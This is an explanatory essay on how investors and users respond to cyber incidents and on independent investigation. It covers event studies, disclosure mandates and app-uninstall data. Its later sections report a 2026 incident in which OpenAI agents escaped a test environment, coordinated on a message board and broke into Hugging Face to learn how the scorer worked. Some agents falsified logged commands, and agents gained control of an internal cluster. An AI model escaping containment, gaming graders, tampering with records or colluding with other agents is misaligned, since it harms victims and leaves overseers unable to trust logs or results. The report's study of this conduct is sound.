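√(1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 1.9

An estimate that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would then be only about 1.6 away, which is too close to rule out chance.

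Data breaches, however, cost companies 1.3 per cent of their value on average, or $1.9 billion, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2 per cent. Ransomware attacks, which lock a company out of its own systems, had no clear effect. Maréchal and colleagues tested many characteristics, including the year, the industry and the news source, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. The data breach finding is more credible than the health finding because Campbell, Gordon and colleagues had already found in 2003 that share prices fell reliably only when intruders reached confidential data.

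### Too few filings to settle the question

A study of 50 filings can detect only a large average effect. In Block's data the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary between filings, was 9.36 per cent. If we round it to 10 per cent, the standard error of the average is

10 ÷ √50 ≈ 1.4 percentage points

Researchers usually call an effect significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, which here means a fall of about 2.8 points. If the true average fall were 3 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than 40 per cent of the time. The true average fall would have to be about 4 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

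If the true fall were 0.89 per cent, as Maréchal and colleagues estimated, a study of 50 filings would find a significant fall only about 9 per cent of the time. Any significant result would overstate the fall at least threefold, because it would have to exceed 2.8 points. Detecting such a small effect reliably would take about 1,000 filings, but only 26 companies used Item 1.05 in its first year.

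The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The 95 per cent confidence interval around Block's estimate runs from a fall of about 5.6 per cent to one of about 0.5 per cent, so it includes a fall of 0.89 per cent. The studies also cover different incidents. Companies in Block's data had judged their incidents serious enough to report under Item 1.05, whereas a newswire may report an attack that causes no lasting damage.

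Block's interval is probably too narrow. The 54 filings come from only 36 companies, 15 of which filed two or three times. Block treats each filing as a separate incident, but many of the repeats are probably updates on the same attack, since half of the companies in Debevoise's first-year count had filed amendments. If there were 36 independent cases with the same average and spread, the standard error would rise from 1.3 to 1.6 points and the result would be borderline significant. Block also doesn't adjust for market movements, but this is less worrying because US shares generally rose during this period, so subtracting that rise would make the average fall slightly larger.

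Neither study measures the full cost of an incident. When a company closes its factories or its website goes down, investors may sell before it files anything. Stryker, a maker of medical devices, disclosed an incident under Item 8.01 on 11 March 2026 and published an update on the disruption the next day under another heading. If it had used Item 1.05 a month later, its share price might have barely moved, because investors would already have known most of what had happened.

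### Why a price can respond to a filing that few people read

Many shareholders never read a Form 8-K, but a few professional investors who do can be enough to move the price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and a handful of fund managers learn from a filing that a cyberattack has stopped production. They estimate the shares are now worth $48 and sell until the price settles near that level. Someone who buys the next day pays the lower price even if they have never heard of the attack.

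Few people download a typical bank's filings, but some of them may manage large funds, so low readership is not a good reason to dismiss a disclosure aimed at investors. Professional readers can also act before the official announcement, as DeFi traders did when they sold governance tokens of hacked protocols. Professional readers are less reliable when judging small companies, which fewer analysts follow, and they can misjudge an incident as easily as the company can.

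Customers do not get the same protection, because a security expert who closes an account after a breach does not make anyone else's data safer. The expert helps other customers only by publishing advice they can use, or by being one of enough people leaving that the bank has to improve.

### Does compulsory disclosure make companies more valuable?

When a company's share price falls on bad news, that shows the news was informative, but not whether investors benefit from requiring companies to disclose it. According to Maréchal and colleagues, Gordon, Loeb and Sohail found in 2010 that companies that voluntarily disclosed information about their security were worth more than those that did not. But this may be because well-run companies are more willing to talk about their security. A legal mandate provides a better test because it also covers companies that would have preferred to say nothing.

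Since the 1930s, US companies listed on the major stock exchanges had been required to publish regular financial reports. In 1964, the US extended the requirements to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the companies that had to change most with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation, which already followed the rules.

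Between the time the law was proposed and the time it took effect, the most affected companies' shares gained 11.5 to 22.1 per cent more than those of the comparison companies. They also gained about 3.5 per cent in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. The smaller figure is stronger evidence of cause and effect because companies started complying on different dates, whereas many other things could have affected over-the-counter shares during the law's long passage.

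Investors seem to have valued the requirement itself, possibly because managers who must publish their results find it harder to enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. Some of the gain may have been a transfer from managers rather than new wealth. The result is compatible with share prices falling after Item 1.05 filings, since a share may be worth more because its owner expects to hear bad news promptly, and still lose value when that news arrives. However, regular accounts are very different from notices of cyberattacks, and the 1964 result does not show that Item 1.05 has raised the value of any company.

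### Inspecting the auditors

Investors must also decide whether to believe what a company publishes. For financial accounts, they rely partly on an outside auditor whom the company pays. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect these auditors. Until then, the profession had largely relied on audit firms reviewing each other's work.

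The board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors check some of a firm's audits for serious mistakes, and the board publishes what they find without naming the audited companies. It publishes criticisms of the firm's own quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) tested whether the inspections made investors more willing to trust company accounts. They measured how strongly share prices responded when profits were higher or lower than investors had expected. An unexpectedly good profit figure should raise the share price more if investors trust it than if they suspect the company has inflated it.

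The inspection regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so companies already under it could be compared with those not yet under it. Once inspections had begun, prices responded more strongly to profit surprises, and trading increased around the publication of annual reports. The staggered timing makes it less likely that these changes were caused by other reforms of the same period, which could also have made accounts more credible.

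This is some of the best evidence that independent oversight can make people believe what a company says. It comes from routine oversight of many audits, so it does not show that a single investigation after an incident would have the same effect. Item 1.05 does not require anyone outside the company to check its account of a cyber incident, although the SEC can penalise a false one.

### A falling share price does not mean that customers left

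A company's share price can fall by about the same amount after a breach for different reasons. Suppose a company worth $1 billion discloses a breach and its shares fall by 3 per cent, or $30 million. Investors may expect it to spend $30 million on repairs, lawyers and fines but keep every customer. Or they may expect no such costs but think that departing customers will reduce profits by $3 million a year for ten years. Customers could also start using better passwords or sharing less data, and the share price might not move at all.

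Sales and deposits are better evidence of what customers did. Lending, Minnick and Schorno found in 2018 that banks lost deposits after data breaches and other companies lost sales, according to Maréchal and colleagues' review of earlier research. Kamiya and colleagues found in 2021 that sales growth slowed after cyberattacks. These results suggest that some customers respond, but sales can also fall because an attack stops a company from taking orders.

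Investors can still prompt changes that benefit customers. Managers who own shares lose money when the price falls, and lenders can charge risky borrowers more. Jensen and Paine, whose 2023 work Maréchal and colleagues also review, studied US towns and cities after ransomware attacks. Bond investors did not demand noticeably higher interest in the first month. Over the next two years, the towns and cities spent more on information technology, and their borrowing costs gradually fell. Jensen and Paine think investors were rewarding better security, which would have protected residents whether or not they heard about the attack.

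## What have users of AI systems done after publicised incidents?

The clearest user reaction to an AI company in 2026 followed a military contract rather than a safety failure. On 28 February OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War (the Defence Department), and many Americans deleted its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's revenue and customer numbers kept rising after the disclosure, although the figures are too coarse to rule out a modest loss of business.

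### The rush to delete ChatGPT

In the February dispute, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, allow the military to use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. OpenAI then took over the contract, worth up to $200 million, and said its own deal contained the safeguards Anthropic had wanted. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to moving to Claude. They objected to OpenAI's conduct, although ChatGPT had not malfunctioned and they had not lost money or data.

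Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower.

| ChatGPT in the US | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls, 28 February | +295% | The day before |
| Uninstalls, 28 February to 3 March | +200% | The previous 30 days |
| Downloads, 28 February | −13% | The day before |
| One-star reviews, 28 February | +775% | The day before |
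| Daily users, 28 February | −13% | The day before |
| Daily users, latest figure | −2% | The previous week |

A day-over-day rise of 295 per cent means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but it does not show how many people that was. If, for example, 1 user in 5,000 deleted the app on Friday, then about 4 in 5,000 deleted it on Saturday and the rest kept it.

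The percentage also depends on whether the day before was typical. According to Lee, uninstalls had risen by an average of 9 per cent a day over the previous month. The daily figures must have swung up and down, because steady growth at that rate would have multiplied uninstalls by 13 in 30 days. The comparison with the whole previous month is therefore more reliable. It suggests that uninstalls ran at about three times their usual level for four days, or roughly eight normal days' worth of extra uninstalls.

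People who deleted the ChatGPT app may have kept using ChatGPT in a web browser. Daily users of the app fell by 13 per cent on Saturday but were only 2 per cent below the previous week, so part of the fall may be an ordinary weekend lull. Website visits on Sunday were 17 per cent below the previous week, but Lee gives the comparison date as 23 February, a Monday, so the weekend may explain some of that fall too.

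Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on the same Saturday and overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads on 2 March. App Store rank reflects current downloads rather than total use, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's US daily users grew by about 27 per cent between Friday and Sunday. If the 60-to-1 ratio also held in the US, that increase equalled less than 0.5 per cent of ChatGPT's users there.

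Some of Claude's rise had other causes. It ranked 124th in late January and had been climbing since, helped by Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT.

### How long the shift lasted

Lee's figures end on 3 March, when uninstalls were still 8 per cent higher than the day before, so they don't show when the rush ended. Later totals suggest the losses were small compared with ChatGPT's growth. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on OpenAI's finances. But that total doesn't show whether the people who left in February came back or newcomers replaced them.

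Business spending at first appears to show a lasting shift towards Anthropic. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to US businesses, publishes a monthly index of how many of its customers pay each AI company. In January, 35.9 per cent paid OpenAI and 19.5 per cent paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). By April, OpenAI had fallen to 32.3 per cent and Anthropic had risen to 34.4 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

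The dispute may have helped Anthropic, which gained about 5 percentage points a month over that period, compared with 2.8 points in January. But its share had quadrupled over the year to April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), and most of that year came before the dispute. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian links Anthropic's rise to its success in coding and a popular agent. OpenAI's decline also came late. If the reported changes are in percentage points, it lost 3.6 points, 2.9 of them in April, more than a month after the deal.

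### Business customers after the July break-in

The same index has monthly figures for the period around the Hugging Face incident, but they are not comparable with the spring figures because Ramp changed its method in between.

| 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 2.9 |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 3.8 |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% | 4.0 |
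| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | 3.1 |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 |

The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) and the October figures from Kharazian. The July and September figures follow from the monthly changes given in the sources for August and October.

OpenAI's share did not fall in any month after the disclosure, but the incident could still have slowed its growth. Between June and October its share rose by 1.1 points while Anthropic's rose by 2.4, so a simple difference-in-differences calculation puts the effect of the incident at −1.3 points. That calculation assumes the two companies would otherwise have grown equally, but Anthropic was already growing faster. In June alone it gained 1.4 points while OpenAI lost 0.1. If that had continued, Anthropic would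 have gained 6 points more than OpenAI over the next four months, instead of 1.3.

Anthropic is also a poor comparison because it soon disclosed three similar incidents of its own. The measure would miss many of the ways a worried business could respond. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the index counts any business that pays for an AI product during the month. A company that cut its use of OpenAI's models by 90 per cent would still count.

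Businesses can also add a second supplier without dropping the first. In October the two companies' shares added up to 85.4 per cent, although only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both. The table would not change if these businesses moved most of their work from one supplier to the other.

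Spending figures are closer to actual use, but they moved in OpenAI's favour. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, reports that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic among Ramp's customers in August. In October, spending on OpenAI's tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text, grew by 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's.

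In August, after the incident, median AI spending among the top 1 per cent of spenders fell by 9.7 per cent, to $7,205 per employee per month across all suppliers. Ramp attributes the fall to summer holidays, price cuts and a move towards cheaper models.

One survey covered AI agents, which buyers might have been most nervous about. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 53 of 162 companies surveyed in August named OpenAI as their main platform for running agents, more than named any other supplier. However, the survey covers only one point in time, and companies would probably need more than a few weeks to rebuild their systems on another platform.

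### What a survey from before the news can show

The research firm ETR regularly surveys technology buyers about their spending plans. Its July survey went out around 1 July, roughly three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the respondents could not have been reacting to it. In *So This Is How AIs Attack*, Montenegro and Ashley (2026) rightly use this timing to argue that the incident cannot have caused the earlier decline in ETR's measure of OpenAI's momentum, which had been weakening for almost three years.

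They go further and call the incident "a trust event worth watching, not a spend event". They published this three days after the disclosure, when few companies could have changed their budgets. The July survey cannot support the claim because it could not have detected an effect of any size. It can only serve as a baseline for a survey after 21 July. Even then, a further fall in the company's score might only continue the earlier decline, and a rise might come from the models OpenAI released in September.

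### Revenue, and the millions that the incident cost

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the three months to September, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. It grew by 17 per cent in the previous quarter. 孙 adds that business revenue doubled, consumer revenue rose by 20 per cent, and the company gained about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones. Revenue at Anthropic, its closest rival, grew at a similar rate in the same quarter, by about 47 per cent.

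These results rule out a mass departure but not a smaller loss. If the incident had cost OpenAI 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter, growth without it would have been about 53 per cent instead of 50. Nobody could detect that difference in a period when the company also released new models, cut prices and sold more agents, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits for its recovery. The disclosure also came three weeks into the quarter. A fair comparison with February would need daily usage and uninstall figures for late July.

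*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune in August, reported that the incident was costing OpenAI millions, referring to the cost of its investigation rather than lost customers. OpenAI had used 3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips to search its records for signs of what the agents had done. Experts told Forlini that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and she considers $7 million a safe guess. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $7 million in revenue in about an hour and a half.

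The $7 million may not be extra spending, because OpenAI could have taken the computing time from its research budget. On the other hand, the figure leaves out what may be a larger loss, since one of the company's engineers said it was deliberately slowing research to improve security. Forlini also expects the handling of the incident to affect the price of OpenAI's initial public offering. The company has since postponed the offering until 2027, but Montenegro and Ashley were already citing reports of a possible delay three days after the disclosure, alongside pressures on OpenAI unrelated to the break-in.

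### Trust after a visible mistake

Experiments can isolate the effect of an AI system's error because the researchers decide who sees it. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) recruited 364 people online to work with what they were told was an AI image classifier. Some played military operators looking for security risks, while others played social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures.

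Each person saw the system classify 14 images. For most participants, it made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either mild or severe, and came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, and was 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

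In the military setting, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, the estimated fall was 0.55 points and was not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people were more forgiving in the social media setting, but this is doubtful. The overall analysis found no significant difference between the two settings, and the experiment's 16 groups averaged only 23 people each, too few to reliably distinguish a fall of 0.55 points from one of 0.85 or from no fall.

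The effect of timing is more useful for understanding incidents. Participants gave their rating straight after the last image, so a late error was still fresh in their minds. Those who saw the error first rated the system only after watching it get 13 images right, and some said this had changed their minds. A poll taken in the week after an AI incident would therefore probably find less trust than one taken three months later, even if nobody had investigated or fixed anything. If an independent audit came out in between, it might get credit for a recovery in trust that would have happened without it.

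The experiment measured what people said about the system, not whether they kept using it, and the two can differ. Freel and colleagues cite an older experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people still relied on an automated engine monitor after it had failed in a simulated catastrophe. They also cite research on social robots, which found that explanations did little to repair trust once an error had serious consequences. This suggests that post-incident audits may do little to restore trust, although people might be more willing to accept an explanation from an independent investigator.

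Buyers' stated worries are also a poor guide to what they will buy. Montenegro and Ashley's firm, Futurum, surveyed 933 cybersecurity decision-makers in the first half of 2026. Of these, 57 per cent said they were highly concerned about the security of AI agents, and 56 per cent agreed that they lacked the technical means to detect or contain a compromised one. Yet the share of businesses paying for AI in Ramp's index rose from 46.8 per cent in January to 50.6 per cent in April. The two sources cover different companies, but this level of concern did not stop the market from growing.

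The participants in the experiment saw the system fail at the task they were using it for, but most people who heard about the Hugging Face break-in did not. ChatGPT's users read that agents had misbehaved in a test in which OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals to help with hacking. Someone who gets 20 useful answers a day has 600 favourable experiences in a month to weigh against one news story. They might be right to think that the story is weak evidence about the quality of the next answer. It is better evidence about whether OpenAI can control its most capable systems, but a failure to control them would endanger everyone, including users who cancel their subscriptions.

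### Why so few customers seem to have left

The response to the July incident was probably weak partly because ordinary users lost nothing, like insured depositors at a failing bank. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people who deleted ChatGPT in February had not lost anything either.

The lack of a clearly safer rival fits both events better. In February the two companies had publicly taken opposite sides on the same question, so users who disliked OpenAI's decision had an obvious alternative. By early August Anthropic had found that its models had also broken into outside systems, so users had little reason to think that switching would make anyone safer. People can also use a boycott to protest a decision that a company could reverse, but OpenAI had not intended the break-in and was already promising to prevent another. With only two events, we cannot tell which of these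 differences mattered most.

Habit seems a weaker explanation, at least for businesses. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) describes companies moving back and forth as each developer releases a new model. Kharazian attributed the disappointing uptake of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, to its price and a data retention requirement. Anthropic had told users that it must keep their data for 30 days, which angered some of them. Business customers therefore do respond to unwelcome news about their own data or costs. Consumers may be more attached to a chatbot that remembers their past conversations, but Claude had recently added a feature for importing such memories, which made it easier to leave ChatGPT in February.

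People who use AI at work often don't choose which model they use. According to Ramp, some companies impose default models on all their staff to save money, so an employee who distrusts OpenAI after reading about the break-in may have to keep using its models. Kharazian also finds that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If those large buyers choose mainly on price and performance, total revenue will hardly reflect the worries of millions of users.

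Some customers may have stayed with OpenAI but become more careful. A company could stop its agents from changing files without a person's approval, or keep them away from sensitive systems, and still pay OpenAI the same amount. Security buyers were planning such measures before the incident. In Futurum's survey, 39 per cent put finding unapproved AI systems or managing their security among their top three priorities, and 38 per cent chose tighter control over the identities and permissions that agents use. Comparing companies' records of agents' permissions and approvals from before and after 21 July would show whether the news made them more cautious.

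## What can users of an AI system check for themselves, and what can an outside investigator add?

OpenAI's business kept growing after the Hugging Face break-in, but its customers could not check whether its most powerful systems were under control. They could test ChatGPT's answers, but a model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the break-in. Outside investigators later established how many agents took part and what they were trying to do, using records that OpenAI chose to share.

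### What users can see in three kinds of service

Anyone with the right skills can inspect a DeFi protocol before depositing money, because its code and transactions are on a public blockchain. Few depositors have those skills, and some risks lie outside the blockchain. Depositors could have looked up the setting that made KelpDAO's bridge rely on one verifier, but they could not have inspected the computers the verifier ran on.

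A bank's customers can see much less, but others check the bank for them. Auditors examine its accounts, supervisors can demand its records, and insurance protects most customers if auditors and supervisors miss a problem. Supervisors sometimes keep bad findings to themselves, as India's central bank did for several months after auditing the cooperative bank.

Users of an AI system see only how it handles their own requests. A business can log what AI agents do on its computers and rerun a fixed set of test questions to see whether an update has made a model worse. These checks do not show what the developer changed, how often the model fails for other customers, or what the developer does with models it has not released. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can at least keep the same version for as long as they like.

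| | DeFi protocol | Bank | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can check | Code, transactions and deposits | Their own account, published accounts and insurance cover | Answers and actions on their own tasks |
| What they cannot see | Systems outside the blockchain | Individual loans and many supervisory findings | Other users' failures, internal models and the developer's logs |
| Who can check for them | Anyone with the skills | Auditors, and supervisors with legal powers | Mostly researchers whom the developer invites |

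Rare failures are especially hard for one person to detect. Someone who asks 20 questions a day for a month and sees no serious error has 600 good answers. With 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about

3 ÷ 600 = 0.5 per cent

or one answer in 200. If the true rate were one in 10,000, this user would wait 500 days on average for the first failure. A developer that answered 100 million questions a day would have 10,000 failures in its logs every day. It would still have to recognise them as failures, but nobody else could even try to count them.

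### Hugging Face disclosed first

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first outsider to detect it. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped them and announced the intrusion on 16 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records, but when it made the announcement it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

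OpenAI (2026) took responsibility five days later and added details in stages. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the disclosures that followed.

| Date (2026) | Who disclosed | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, but nobody knew whose |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents ran on its models, including one it called "pre-release" |
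| 28 July | OpenAI | That model was a prototype it had never meant to release, and agents had also used four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical post-mortem, with evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The agents had coordinated on an improvised message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood Research | Full reports |

At first, OpenAI did not know it was involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, it began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. According to its technical report, OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The two companies needed to compare records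 to see that they were investigating the same incident.

The alert came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's first notice said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which readers could easily have taken to mean that the team had caught the attack.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, soon called on developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted to know what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. METR wanted independent researchers to be involved, preferably doing this work themselves or at least reviewing it. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate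 the attack.

### What the independent report added

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, people had believed only one or two agents were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The main text of OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions at length but does not give these totals.

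The investigators also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to take test solutions. METR found that within hours of making contact with each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

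OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly accepts this explanation. It acknowledges that many agents kept attacking after they had the right answers, but still calls looking up solutions a primary cause. The difference matters to anyone who relies on test results, because a stolen answer invalidates the result of one exercise, while an agent that can fool the scorer could make all its results worthless.

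METR also found that some agents had tampered with the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI, by contrast, states in its technical report that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

These accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a record after the system had stored it, while METR counted false entries that the system stored as received. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators could not resolve the question before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the records were intact.

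METR would have missed the tampering if it had stopped after its first visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 selected transcripts and then another 200. To check whether these were complete, the investigators picked random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

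OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all of the others to a particular agent. They learned that agents had successfully falsified some entries only after they had this larger set. Outsiders can use the same method in other investigations to check whether a company's selection of records is complete, by comparing it with a second source. The second source must also be reliable, and in this case it too came from OpenAI.

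### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the period for the investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts it provided were from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore saw little of the warnings before the attack. Some of their data ran past 13 July, but they did not analyse what the agents did after that date because it was outside the set period.

OpenAI's own reports describe both the warnings it had and what its agents did afterwards. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and late that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system, which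 also cleared the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. By 19 July, well after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents had gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the missed alert, which outsiders could hardly have discovered on their own. The alert fell within the dates set for METR's investigation, but METR could not examine why the test continued because that was not one of the seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI.

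| What a user might ask | OpenAI's answer | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents recognise that the attack was outside their task? | Some did, and a few refused to join | Yes, but most joined anyway |
| Why did early warnings not stop the tests? | Leaders handling the July outage did not grasp their significance, and a review continues | Outside its scope |
| Did training cause the behaviour? | Training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have contributed | Outside its scope |
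| Would the safeguards on public products have prevented it? | They would have flagged many of the dangerous actions | Outside its scope |
| Will the repairs work? | OpenAI lists new controls and monitoring | Outside its scope |

ChatGPT's users would probably care most about the last two questions, but for those they can rely only on what OpenAI reports. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software in its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once. If one agent in ten would otherwise compromise a system, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 1,000, or 20 among 20,000 agents.

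Readers also noticed what was missing. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, although METR reports that the instructions clearly told them to use only the intended method. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* complained that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. One asked why nobody outside OpenAI had investigated the agents' takeover of the company's own systems. Another was grateful for the report and thought it much better than having only the company's version.

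### What readers of a public risk report can know

Some developers invite outsiders to review their safety claims before anything goes wrong. Anthropic withholds some material from the risk reports it publishes, and METR reviews parts of those reports with access to more than the public version contains.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

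Someone who read only the public version could have learned about some lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among its topics a case of unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources. But a reader could not have known from the public version whether the omitted examples were better or worse than the published ones. METR's review supplied that information without publishing the omitted examples.

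METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters as much as the agreement itself. If the risk is low because a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model. A conclusion based on strong safeguards might last longer. A customer who heard only that an independent reviewer had agreed with Anthropic would not know which reason applied.

METR's agreement is more informative because METR sometimes disagrees. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that another catastrophic risk, from AI automating research and development, was very low. METR was more favourable in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), where it found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly. METR had read the unredacted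 report and described what the public version left out, so readers could judge how much they were missing.

### What makes an investigation credible

A company can influence an investigation without lying, for example by choosing the investigator, the dates or the records. A credible investigation therefore needs conditions that limit this influence.

| Condition | What can happen without it | The METR and Redwood investigation |
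|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company appoints the investigator | The company chooses a lenient one | OpenAI agreed to the investigators and could have refused |
| The investigator's income does not depend on the company | Criticism costs the investigator future work | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Full access to records, staff and systems | The investigator sees a favourable selection | Nearly complete transcripts and interviews with nine researchers, but no access to the main model |
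| The investigator can follow the evidence | Awkward dates or decisions stay out of view | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Someone preserves the evidence early | Records disappear or change | OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July |
| The investigator decides what to publish | The company removes embarrassing findings | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
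| The investigator states what is missing | Readers assume that the report is complete | METR stated that no important removals had gone unmentioned |

The investigation did well on the last condition and fairly well on access, but poorly on appointment and scope. METR published both the scale of the attack and the evidence of tampering, so OpenAI evidently did not use its power over the text to remove every unwelcome finding. But that power could have affected the report in less visible ways. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

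An investigator that refuses a fee is still not fully independent if a developer controls its access. It may hesitate to criticise that developer, just as a smart contract auditor may hesitate to criticise a protocol that pays it. METR, for example, relied on the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks from agents that developers use internally. Investigators would have less to lose by being blunt if a public body could appoint them and compel access. One LessWrong commenter suggested the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, as a model.

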